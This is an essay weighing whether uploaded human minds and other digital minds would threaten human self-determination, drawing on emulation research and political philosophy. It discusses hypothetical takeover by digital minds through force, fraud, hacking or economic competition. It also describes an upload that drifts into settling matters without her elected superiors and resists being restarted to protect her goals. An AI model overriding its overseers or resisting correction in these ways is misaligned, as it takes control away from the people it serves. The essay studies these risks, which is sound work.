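# Are digital minds a threat to human self-determination? The arguments for and against

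## What uploads are and why some people fear them

An upload is a working software copy of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and the connections between them, build a model from the scan, and run the model on a computer. This technology is called whole brain emulation, whether the brain is a person's or an animal's. If it worked, the copy would remember what the person remembered, hold the same opinions and be able to do the same job. Nobody has uploaded a human or any other animal, although a company claimed in March 2026 to have uploaded a fruit fly.

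Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware. They include uploads, which are copied from brains, and built AI, which people design or train. Some writers fear that digital minds, especially uploads, would take away humanity's power to decide its own future, for three reasons. Digital minds might want things that biological humans do not want, and work towards them. They might work and reproduce so much more efficiently than humans that nobody would need human labour, which would leave humans with little to bargain with. They might also need the energy, land and materials that humans live on. One of these reasons can apply without the others. For example, an upload with ordinary human wishes could still undercut a human lawyer's fees, and an upload with alien wishes might run too slowly and cost too much to threaten anyone.

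The idea of uploading is older than the technology it requires. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation of it. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson predicted that uploads would copy themselves until wages fell close to the least that any of them would accept, and that selection among the copies would reshape what they valued. He still expected total wealth to rise, and he thought people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay or segregate them. In 2008 the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap of what a scan would have to capture and what a computer would have to reproduce. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) returned to the same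 questions and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

In Hanson's scenario, uploads arrived before human-level AI. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, and some people now want uploads as a defence against AI. One of them is Michael Andregg, chief executive of Eon Systems, the company behind the fruit fly claim. Andregg's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) presents uploading as a way for humans to keep up with AI. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, came to the subject hoping that AI models shaped by human brains would act on human values. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons is now less certain of that, given how quickly AI has developed.

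### Making an upload

A mind could conceivably be uploaded by more than one route. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a gradual route, in which tiny devices each learn to imitate a single neuron and then replace it, and a nondestructive route, which would need far finer brain imaging than any expected soon. Most people expect the first route available to be one that destroys the brain in order to read it.

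Uploading starts with preserving the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals such as aldehydes, cool it until decay stops, or do both. Whether this preserves a person's memories depends on where the brain stores them. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on long-term preservation. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer to the question about memory, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. People who work on preservation are likely to be optimistic about it, but some respondents still wanted better validation, such as an experiment that decodes a memory from preserved tissue.

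Machines cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and electron microscopes photograph each slice. Software traces every neuron from one image to the next and rebuilds it in three dimensions. People check the result, because the software sometimes fuses two cells or cuts a branch short. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.

A connectome computes nothing by itself. It shows which cell touches which and how many times, but, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explains in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), it does not show how strong the signal is at each contact or how learning changes it. Modellers have to add rules. The simplest common rule, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats a cell as a leaking container of charge:

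τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

Here V is the cell's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, I the current arriving from other cells, R the resistance of the membrane and τ the time over which the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires, signals to its neighbours and resets. More detailed models simulate individual ion channels. Both kinds of model need numbers, ideally chosen by fitting them to recordings of the same brain when it was alive. The last step is to run the model with a real or virtual body. Hanson thought an upload cut off from the world would probably go mad.

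Uploading a brain would not require anyone to understand how it thinks. Hanson compared it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who understands the language can do without understanding what the code does. Researchers would need a good model of each small part of the brain and a complete record of how the parts connect, and the upload would then have the person's memories, skills and wishes. Hanson thought writing an AI from scratch, by contrast, would require real insight into intelligence. That difference has shrunk, because developers now train their systems and often cannot explain what the training produced. But an upload would still get its wishes from a human life, whereas a built AI gets them from whatever its developers rewarded.

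A chatbot that imitates a real person is built AI too, however good the likeness. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to explain why. They call a model a simulation if it matches the outputs of the original, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The diary model is a simulation, because a diary holds too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

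"Digital twin" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In medicine it usually means a model fitted to one patient's scans, for example to estimate where seizures begin. Such a model represents whole regions of the brain and does not include the patient's memories. *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (IFLScience, 2026) uses the phrase for a re-creation of a single brain that can still learn and respond like the original, which is close to an upload.

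### Five properties, and two disputes

The arguments that uploads threaten humans rely on several properties an upload would have because it is software. The most important is that it could be copied. Hanson pointed out that a copy needs no childhood or training. Copying an uploaded contract lawyer would produce a second one, identical at first but diverging as their experiences differed. A copy kept in storage as a backup would let an upload survive the destruction of its hardware. An upload's speed would depend on the machine running it. Hanson described an upload running about 260 times faster than a human, in a body seven millimetres tall, though he assumed nanomechanical computers that nobody has built.

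Editing means changing the stored mind directly. Andregg counts it among the attractions of being an upload. But uploads would be made by people who can copy a brain without understanding it, so they could alter the file without knowing what the change would do, though they could test changes on copies. Deletion is the power of whoever controls the hardware to stop or erase an upload. Copying limits that power, because erasing one copy doesn't affect a backup hidden elsewhere.

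Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. On consciousness, Chalmers sides with functionalists, who hold that the right causal organisation is enough, against those who think consciousness requires living tissue. He asks what would happen if someone's neurons were replaced one by one with perfect electronic substitutes, and finds it hard to believe that experience would vanish when a single neuron was replaced, or fade without the person noticing. He is unsure about identity. If the original survives the scan, the upload seems to be only a copy, and it is hard to see why destroying the original would make that copy the same person. The practitioners McKenzie and colleagues surveyed were divided over whether emulation would count as revival.

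Arguments about wages and resources don't depend on whether uploads are conscious or are the same people as the humans they came from, because these arguments concern only what uploads do. Consciousness matters a great deal to whether uploads should have rights and votes, and to what humans may do to protect themselves. Identity matters to what humans would lose if uploads held power. If uploads are the people they came from, some humans would be part of that world in another form.

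### Flies, mice and people in 2026

The most complete work so far is on the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts where neurons pass signals. Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley used it to build a running model with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They took the wiring pattern and the number of contacts from the connectome. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, nearly everything else was either predicted by another model or set to one value for every cell in the brain.

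The Berkeley group tested the model on feeding. They switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity through several steps to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They also made predictions about the cells in between and checked them by activating the same cells in living flies with light. Some predictions held and others failed. This is a striking result for such a crude model, and it shows that wiring alone carries a lot of information about function. But the result is narrow. Schons notes that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with the feeding response.

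Eon Systems gave this model a virtual body. In March 2026 the company released a video of the fly walking, grooming itself and eating, and Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Much of the press accepted this description. Infobae's *De ratones a moscas de la fruta* (2026) announced the first complete digital transfer of a living creature's brain connectivity. It gave the fly's brain about 4,000 neurons and 130,000 connections, which is too low by a factor of more than thirty for the neurons and several hundred for the connections.

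Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, the model runs for 15 milliseconds, and software reads the activity of a few "descending" neurons. A real fly has more than a thousand of these, which carry commands from its brain to its body. The readings go to controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and they concede that the visual system activity featured prominently in the video is "somewhat decorative" for now.

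So the brain model picks a behaviour and other software carries it out. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the affair, points out that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The model also lacks the roughly 15,000 neurons of the ventral nerve cord, which turn commands into leg movements in a real fly. The Carboncopies Foundation argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that with a body model this capable, even random signals could make it move like a fly. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation and has no reason to downplay it, wants evidence that activity inside the model matches that inside a real fly.

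Biologists who spoke to The Verge for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) were also critical. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said that Eon had still not explained the 91 per cent figure. Mindplex reports in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Andregg stands by the claim and says that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, the Berkeley model was already a partial upload in 2024, and calling something an upload conveys very little. The virtual fly cannot form long-term memories, and its parts come from several different animals, so it cannot be a copy of any individual fly.

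A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of its brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. Researchers have simulated far more neurons than they have mapped. One simulation, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its builders worked from databases of cell types and connections because no complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain exists.

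The cost of making such a diagram is in dispute. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated $200–300 million for the imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing errors, with the whole job taking up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. Three advances account for most of the drop:

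- expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it;
- protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour;
- PATHFINDER, a Google tool that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

His figure assumes that methods proven on small samples will work on a whole brain. Even if they do, the result would be a map, not an emulation. Schons suggests that a convincing mouse emulation could cost about a billion dollars and arrive some time in the 2030s. Eon has said it wants one within two years.

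The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers have imaged roughly one cubic millimetre of it at the necessary resolution, less than a millionth of its volume, and have fully checked 104 cells. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of biological time, at 1/120th of natural speed. But they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. Raw images of a whole human brain would fill more than two billion terabytes.

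Enough money and storage could eventually solve the mapping problem, but recording the activity of a living brain is harder. No one has captured the firing of every neuron in any adult animal. The most complete recording covers about half of the 302 neurons in a tiny worm, for a few minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recordings of mammals for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to infer how a human neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, or which details an emulation can leave out. Hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the rules by which connections change may all be necessary.

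Schons optimistically guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could come 20 to 50 years later. He also extrapolates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion, so his cost estimate for the emulation holds only if mapping gets much cheaper. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also estimates a few decades, but one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

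Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. People could copy and speed up a generic emulation like any other digital mind, but it would not be an upload of any one person, so nobody could look to the original's character for clues about what it wanted.

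## What human self-determination is and what would count as a threat to it

Human self-determination is the power of biological humans to decide how they live and to reverse those decisions. People exercise it individually when they choose a job, a home or a religion, and collectively when they make laws and replace governments. They can have one kind of power without the other. The subjects of a mild colonial regime may run their private lives largely as they please but have no say in who governs them. A citizen of a democracy can vote and still live in fear of a violent husband.

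### Control over one's own life

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that a person is free in a choice only if nobody else has the power to interfere with it at will. This view, freedom as non-domination, differs from the more familiar idea that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes. Pettit imagines a set of open doors with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. Someone who walks through one meets no obstacle, but only because the doorkeeper allows it.

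The idea goes back to Rome, where a slave was unfree even if his master was kind. Pettit's modern examples include a worker whose employer can fire anyone at will. Even if the employer is considerate and wishes not to have this power, the worker still depends on that consideration lasting. Interference includes blocking an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or manipulating how someone sees it. So a digital mind that could steer people's beliefs whenever it liked would dominate them without physical force.

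Everyone depends on other people to some extent, so Pettit needs a threshold for when dependence makes someone unfree. Under his "eyeball test", people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. This allows for unequal wealth. One citizen may own a yacht while another takes the bus, as long as the yacht's owner can't push the bus passenger around.

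Some critics think non-domination is just another name for being reliably left alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Pettit replies that a master benevolent enough to leave you alone would still be your master. Other critics point to parents, who have a lot of unchecked power over children they love and look after. That example shows that self-determination is one good among several, and that people might sensibly give up some of it for, say, much better medicine, though this would still be a loss.

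### Control over institutions

Under Article 1 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), all peoples have a right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status" and pursue their own development. They may also use their natural wealth for their own ends, and nobody may deprive them of their means of subsistence. Article 25 gives citizens the right to vote, to stand for election and to take part in public affairs.

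The legal text doesn't explain why self-government matters if the rulers are good. Anna Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, compares three explanations by asking what was wrong with colonialism. On the instrumentalist view, colonialism was wrong because colonial governments were unjust. This fits the Congo under King Leopold of Belgium, where up to half the inhabitants died. But on this view, the subjects of a reformed colony that protected their basic rights would have nothing to complain about. Stilz thinks they would have a complaint, because people want to be "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" of the benefits.

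On the democratic view, colonialism was wrong because its subjects had no vote. Stilz finds this too narrow and defends an associative view, on which colonialism was wrong because its subjects could not affirm, as a shared project, the institutions their rulers imposed on them. If digital minds governed humans, good services could satisfy an instrumentalist, but a democrat would also want humans to have the vote. On Stilz's view, humans who had both good services and the vote could still have a claim, though a weaker one, if they persistently felt that the institutions were not theirs.

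Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, also thinks that benevolent rule can be domination. A kindly despot may protect subjects from one another well, but nothing forces the despot to continue. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about Britain's lightly governed American colonies, arguing that if Britain could make the colonists pay one penny, it could also make them pay their last.

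Pettit defines a people as the individuals whom a particular state rules. There is no world state, so humanity as a whole is not a people in his sense. He also concedes that the actual world falls far short of his ideal. The power that humans could lose is therefore divided among separate peoples, and some have much more of it than others. In some countries people can vote a government out, and in others they can only hope for a revolt or for the dictator to die. People living under a harsh autocracy might have little power to lose now, but they could lose even the chance of winning it later if uploads replaced the autocrat. Human autocrats grow old and need human soldiers and tax collectors, while digital rulers might need no human help and could keep backups of themselves.

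### Guardians, poverty and extinction

Suppose digital guardians govern a country of ten million people. They cure most diseases, pay everyone a generous income and rarely interfere. The inhabitants are richer and healthier than almost anyone alive today, but they have no control over their institutions, because they cannot dismiss the guardians or change the constitution. They also keep their private freedoms only as long as the guardians allow it, and the guardians could ban skiing next year if they decided it was too dangerous.

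A poor island republic could be in the opposite position. Its people live by fishing and lack medicine and most comforts, but they hold honest elections and nobody can overrule them. Poverty can still lead to a loss of self-determination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who can't meet their basic needs may submit to an exploitative employer or come to depend on charity. The islanders keep their independence only while they can feed themselves without anyone's permission.

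Humans could also stop being the most capable minds on Earth without losing control. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob may have better judgment than Andrea about when she should drink, but he holds the keys on her instructions. A people could use digital advisers in the same way if it could overrule or dismiss them. Rulers also don't need to be more capable than their subjects, since colonial officials were no cleverer than the people they governed.

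Extinction ends self-determination because nobody is left to exercise it, but a people can die out without anyone taking power from them. An asteroid could kill a self-governing people, or they could choose not to have children. People can also lose power and survive, as the guardians' subjects might for a million years. The chance that digital minds will kill everyone therefore needs to be estimated separately from the chance that they will take control.

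### What makes something a threat

A threat is something that is able to cause a serious loss and likely enough to cause it to warrant precaution. Severity depends on how much power people would lose, how many of them would lose it and whether they could get it back. One rough rule is to take a precaution when

Δp × L > C

Here Δp is how much the precaution lowers the probability of the loss, L is the size of the loss and C is the burden of the precaution, including any harm to the digital minds. A permanent loss of self-determination would make L very large, so even a small reduction in risk could justify a heavy burden. The rule is easy to abuse, because someone who exaggerates L enough can justify almost any precaution.

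Something can threaten human self-determination without intending harm. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds that gain far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Such minds could have stronger moral claims to those resources, and naively respecting these claims could be disastrous for humanity.

If Pettit is right, humans would lose their self-determination as soon as uploads could overrule them at will. The threat would then depend on how likely uploads are to acquire that power. Good character would make uploads less likely to be cruel, which would reassure someone who counts only mistreatment as a loss, but it would not give humans back their control.

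All such probabilities are conditional on somebody making uploads. A long wait would leave more time to prepare, but it is not evidence of how dangerous uploads would be once they existed.

### Force, competition and consent

Humans could lose their self-determination to digital minds by force, by competition or by consent. Force includes seizing weapons, cutting off electricity and threatening to do either. It also includes fraud, because people who are tricked into handing over power have not really agreed to it. Digital minds would use force only if some of them wanted power, or wanted something that they needed power to get.

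Economic competition with digital minds could end human self-determination even if every transaction were voluntary and legal. Firms would hire the cheapest workers and owners would sell to the highest bidders, until humans lost their economic leverage. A fall in income would not by itself be a loss of self-determination, but humans would lose it if they depended for food and energy on minds they could not hold to account.

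Humans could also give up self-determination voluntarily. Sympathy or convenience could lead them to grant rights to digital minds that later outnumber them, or to leave more and more decisions to those minds because the minds decide well.

These routes can combine. For example, people made poor by competition may vote for guardians who promise everyone an income. Precautions against one route may do nothing about another. A switch that shuts down a rebellious upload won't help a human who can't find work, and a law against coups doesn't stop voters from giving power away.

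### Immigrants, corporations and later generations

Immigration, like digital minds, could change who holds power. If immigrants come to outnumber a country's earlier inhabitants and vote differently, its policies will change. But on Pettit's definition, its people will not have lost self-determination. A people need not share a culture or an ancestry, so immigrants who settle and become citizens join it. The earlier inhabitants also keep their votes and liberties.

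Nationalists, who think each cultural nation should have its own state, may disagree. Stilz rejects nationalism because a government that favours one culture fails to treat citizens of other cultures as equals. On her associative view, either the earlier inhabitants or the newcomers could still have a complaint if they persistently cannot regard the country's institutions as their own.

Being in a minority always carries some risk. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that a people powerful enough to resist its government must also be powerful enough to dominate any individual. If he is right, no democracy can free everyone from domination, and living among a majority of uploads would differ from ordinary citizenship only in degree, though the difference could be large. Shulman and Bostrom point out that copying could bring about, in a fraction of a human lifetime,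 population changes that would take humans centuries. A million new copies of one upload would also probably vote the same way, unlike immigrants, who arrive with their own opinions.

Corporations can already threaten a people's self-determination. *The Domination of States* (2016) describes how Pettit extended his ideal to relations between states and powerful private agents such as transnational corporations. A mining company that is a poor country's only large employer may be able to dictate its laws. By the definition above, the company is a threat if it is likely enough to do so. But that would move power from some humans to others, because humans own the company, work for it and can regulate it. A corporation owned and staffed by digital minds would have no human owners or workers to restrain it, and if it dominated enough governments, humans everywhere could lose power.

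Each generation also loses power to the next. Nearly everyone who voted in 1926 is dead, and many of them would have disliked today's laws. It makes more sense to say that self-determination never included a right to have one's descendants agree than to say that every people loses it every few decades. Older people keep their votes while they live, and the young take over gradually and then grow old themselves. Replacement by uploads could be different because uploads would not have to age. If one generation of them took power and kept it, later generations of humans would never hold power.

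Someone could answer that each generation does suffer a real loss and accepts it because death is unavoidable. If so, the comparison is a weak defense of replacement by uploads, since people can choose not to make uploads.

A vote to give up power is harder to classify as either an exercise of self-determination or a threat to it. Suppose nine-tenths of a people choose, in an honest referendum, to let digital guardians rule them forever. The United Nations covenant seems to permit this, because it lets a people freely determine its political status. But the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, describes self-determination as an inalienable right in *General Comment 12* (1984). An inalienable right is normally one that its holder cannot give away.

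As with Andrea's cupboard keys, the answer in such cases may depend on whether the people can take their power back. If they can, they are exercising self-determination by delegating that power. If they can't, the referendum was the last time they exercised it, and the result also binds those who voted no and children who had no vote. They must be able to take the power back in practice, because a constitutional right to dismiss the guardians is little use if the guardians control the army. Other irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir, leave people able to decide other matters afterwards.

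### The objection that uploads are human too

Suppose a schoolteacher named Maria uploads herself and later becomes president. She remembers her pupils, loves her sister and has the same political opinions as before. It seems absurd to say that humans have lost control of the country because Maria runs it. The objection is that being part of humanity depends on a person's mind and history, not on living tissue. On this view, uploads would be human because they would have human minds and histories, so if they ruled, humanity would be ruling itself. Shulman and Bostrom themselves refer to "uploaded human beings".

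The last step is the weakest. Colonial officials were human, and the people they ruled still lacked self-determination. Biological humans would likewise lose their self-determination if uploads could overrule them at will, even if every upload were human. This reply doesn't depend on whether Maria's upload is really Maria. But it makes rule by uploads a new case of some people dominating others, so anyone who thinks it would be worse than tyranny by biological humans has to explain why. The most obvious reasons are that uploads could be copied, could think faster and would not age.

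Copying also makes it unclear how many people are ruling. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or the same person running twice. Either way, if a million copies of Maria held every public office, it would be misleading to say that humanity was governing itself. Maria's upload might not keep her values either, since experience, editing and selection among copies could all change them.

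Defenders of uploading can answer that anyone could join the rulers by uploading too. That would help only if people could afford to upload and could refuse without losing political influence. Someone who could regain that influence only by having their brain destroyed, without knowing whether they would survive as the upload, would not be choosing freely.

This dispute rests on the question of who belongs to the people that governs itself. David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, argues that theories of self-determination inspired by Kant tacitly rely on political identities. If shared identity matters, uploads and biological humans might form one people only if they regarded themselves as one. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, sees problems with a more inclusive principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in it. Under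 that principle, every upload running on Icelandic servers could have a say in an Icelandic electricity tax, and biological humans could claim a say in uploads' decisions about energy.

"Humanity" can mean biological humans, human descendants or bearers of human values. The table shows whether humanity would still govern itself under each meaning. It doesn't consider whether the rulers would dominate anyone.

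| Who governs | Biological humans | Human descendants | Bearers of human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads of particular people, with their values intact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uploads whose values have changed drastically | No | Yes | No |
| Built AI with human values | No | Only if people's creations count as descendants | Yes |
| Biological humans with values alien to ours | Yes | Yes | No |

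Generic emulations, pooled from many brains, are a borderline case of descent. The values-based meaning has an odd consequence in the last row, where a future generation of ordinary humans could fall outside humanity by coming to want different things, even though humans change their values all the time.

The biological meaning of "human" fits the fear of uploads best, because the people who might lose power are biological humans. Adopting it doesn't imply that uploads matter less. A wider meaning wouldn't protect anyone from domination either, because biological humans could accept that Maria and all her copies were fully human and still have no way to remove them from office.

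## Whether uploads would want different things from humans

An upload would start out with the wishes of a particular human, so it isn't obvious why uploads should want anything that humans don't. Someone who fears their agendas, meaning what they want and work towards, has to explain where the difference would come from. The argument has five premises:

1. An upload starts with its original's values.
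2. Its situation gives it interests that biological humans lack, such as cheap hardware, freedom to copy itself and protection from deletion.
3. Its values may drift with experience, or someone may edit them.
4. The people who become uploads will not be typical of humanity.
5. Uploads will have the power to act on the differences.

If all five premises are true, uploads might well use their power for ends that many biological humans oppose, and humans could lose their self-determination as a result. The first premise counts in the uploads' favour. Uploads could differ from humans because they have new interests, because their values have changed, or because the people who were uploaded weren't typical. The argument needs only one of these to be true, but it also needs uploads to have power. Like the arguments about wages and resources, it doesn't depend on whether uploads are conscious.

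Wanting different things need not lead to conflict. A monk and a banker seldom get in each other's way, while two brothers who both want the family farm may end up in court.

### Human motives, good and bad

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues for trusting uploads more than built AI. The more intelligent a mind is, the more thoroughly it can rearrange the world to suit its goals, and most changes on that scale would kill us. Values differ starkly even among animals, and the range of values a designed mind could have seems much wider. Salamon therefore compares building a powerful AI that leaves human arrangements intact to threading a needle. An upload is more of a "known quantity" because it is copied from someone who already has human values. Salamon acknowledged that this has downsides too, illustrating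 them with a picture of marching soldiers.

Salamon doesn't think a world of uploads would be stable. Uploads could design AI faster than humans can, and a clan of copies might take over by trade or by hacking. But she thinks humanity's chances are probably better if uploads come first. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals in an arms race and ran its uploads at a thousand times human speed, the uploads would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety. AI is now so far ahead of brain emulation that nobody should count on that head start, but the point about motives doesn't depend on which technology comes first.

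Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, replies that having human desires, as Stalin did, is very different from caring about other people's. A mind that people could safely trust with superhuman power would have no self-interest, and even devoted parents have some. Societies keep ordinary people in line with police and courts, but an upload that had enhanced itself might be clever enough to evade both. Dearnaley also worries that someone very moral could become an autocrat who manages everyone else's lives for their own good.

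Dearnaley doesn't believe that virtual palaces and servants would satisfy power-hungry uploads, even though these would cost almost nothing. The uploads would also want security, the admiration of their peers, real houses for their living relatives and the ability to make other people behave as they think right. Dictators rarely retire to enjoy their palaces, partly because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power.

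The historical record only partly supports Dearnaley. Most autocrats fought for their position, so, as he concedes, they may be a biased sample. Someone who received great power without seeking it might use it better. Still, a few bad uploads would be enough to do great harm, and nobody can reliably tell in advance who they would be.

Dearnaley goes further and rates uploading as more dangerous than AI, even though he thinks most humans are less badly misaligned than an AI that cares only about making paperclips. His ranking depends on what he thinks engineers can fix. He expects it to be very hard to build an AI without self-interest, but even harder to remove self-interest from an upload, and every upload would have to be persuaded to accept the change. Someone who doubts that developers will build such an AI could agree with everything he says about human nature and still prefer uploads.

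Salamon and Dearnaley both assume that an upload is a faithful copy. So do Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, who suppose that it would begin with the original's memories, personality and values and then be shaped by its own experiences. The first uploads might be less faithful, because early emulations will probably get some of the brain's chemistry wrong, and quite small chemical changes alter how people feel and behave. If the mistake were in the rules by which connections between neurons change, an upload could seem normal for an hour but become a different person over a month. Engineers might also fill gaps in their knowledge by training parts of the model until it performed well. That could make the upload more capable without making it more like the original, and the result would be partly an engineered AI.

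Most errors would probably leave an upload confused or unable to work, which would be terrible for the upload but not very dangerous to anyone else. An error that damaged its conscience but left its abilities intact would be much more dangerous. Some capable humans already have little or no conscience. Dearnaley estimates that a few per cent of people are psychopaths or sociopaths, and some of them are very good at their jobs.

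### A civil servant at 100 times human speed

Suppose a ministry uploads Helen, a conscientious 50-year-old civil servant who decides farmers' appeals about subsidies. The copy is perfect, and the ministry runs it at 100 times human speed, so it experiences 100 years in one calendar year. No computer could do this today, and the Fudan simulation ran 12,000 times slower than the copy would.

On her first morning as an upload, Helen has the same values as before. She loves her husband and son, hates waste and believes that ministers should make the big decisions because voters chose them. But her interests have changed. She now needs electricity to think. The ministry owns the servers she runs on, so a budget cut could end her existence. A hacker could steal her. She no longer needs a hospital or a warm house, although she wants her family to have them.

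Humans could satisfy some of these interests easily. Protection from deletion probably matters most to Helen, and a law and a stored copy could provide it. Cheap energy is harder to provide, because in a cold winter the ministry's servers and the public's heating might need the same electricity. Freedom to copy could take the most resources, since every copy would need its own hardware and energy. Not all uploads would want copies, and Helen may not, but selection among copies would favour those who do.

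So the second premise is true, but it doesn't show by itself that uploads would threaten human self-determination. Farmers want high grain prices and city dwellers want low ones, and democracies manage such conflicts all the time. Uploads would be one more interest group until they had enough power to overrule the others.

Helen's values could change more slowly from her perspective, though still quickly by the calendar. When the minister goes home for the weekend, Helen waits more than eight months of her time for an answer. She accepts this at first, but after a few decades of her time she might settle small matters herself, then larger ones, and stop believing that elected ministers should decide anything urgent. If she slowed down to human speed for an hour every evening to talk to her family, she would still spend 2,300 hours of her time away from them for each hour with them, so most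 of the people she knew well would be other uploads.

It's hard to say how far she would drift. Reviewing Hanson's book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an upload) for Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that human nature is largely constant. He finds Shakespeare's characters and the Roman historians at least as easy to understand as modern ones. This is some evidence that people stay recognisable through enormous changes in how they live. But every Roman had a human body, a childhood and a short life. After a year on the server, Helen would be 150, older than any human has been, and would have spent two-thirds of her life as software.

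An upload who experienced a century in one calendar year might be wiser and kinder by the end of it. But other people would have had only that year to notice how she was changing, so an annual review would come far too late.

The ministry could limit Helen's drift by restarting her from a saved copy. Salamon points out that someone could do this to keep an upload's goals fixed, with or without its consent. A monthly restart would limit her drift to about eight years' worth, but it would erase everything she had learned in that time. In a comment on Caplan's review, Hanson notes that workers in many jobs benefit from what they learn over time about customers, tools and suppliers. After eight years of friendships and work, Helen would also have good reason to resist a restart, because it would threaten what she most wants to protect.

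Editing Helen would raise a different problem. Salamon warns that brains can quickly become inhuman once people start editing them. An edit meant to make her more patient might leave her indifferent. If the ministry ordered the edit, her new goals would partly be the ministry's.

### Whom to upload first

Whoever runs the first uploading project will choose the starting values of the first uploads. Feygin and colleagues compare this to deciding what sort of god we want. They review how institutions selected judges, astronauts and donors for the Human Genome Project, and they advise against a popular election.

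Feygin and colleagues' ideal candidate for uploading is a volunteer between 21 and 65 who avoids conflict, is satisfied with life, and cares more about achievement and other people's welfare than about power or tradition. They would exclude members of the research team and their relatives, as well as anyone with a conviction for a violent crime, a serious brain injury or one of several psychiatric diagnoses. Applicants would fill in deliberately tedious questionnaires, and the finalists would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed. If possible, the team would upload several AI safety researchers together, in case one went rogue.

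Uploading a team seems more useful than testing for character. The tests would show how people behave when they are being watched and have little power, whereas an upload might have great power and no effective supervision. Someone who wanted to be uploaded in order to rule would also have the strongest reason to appear modest. A team depends less on any one member's virtue, although people from the same profession who have lived together for months may all make the same mistake.

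Volunteers for uploading would be unusual even before anyone tested them. If the scan destroyed the brain, few parents of young children would apply. The applicants would mostly be people who were dying, who didn't mind huge risks or who felt certain that the upload would be them. They might differ from the public in their religion, politics and ties to living people. That makes the fourth premise very plausible, but untypical people aren't necessarily worse, and a selected group could be unusually kind.

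Even if the first laboratory chose carefully whom to upload, the second laboratory also wouldn't have to do the same. Once uploading became cheap, who was uploaded would depend on who paid rather than on a committee's decision.

### Caplan's docile workers

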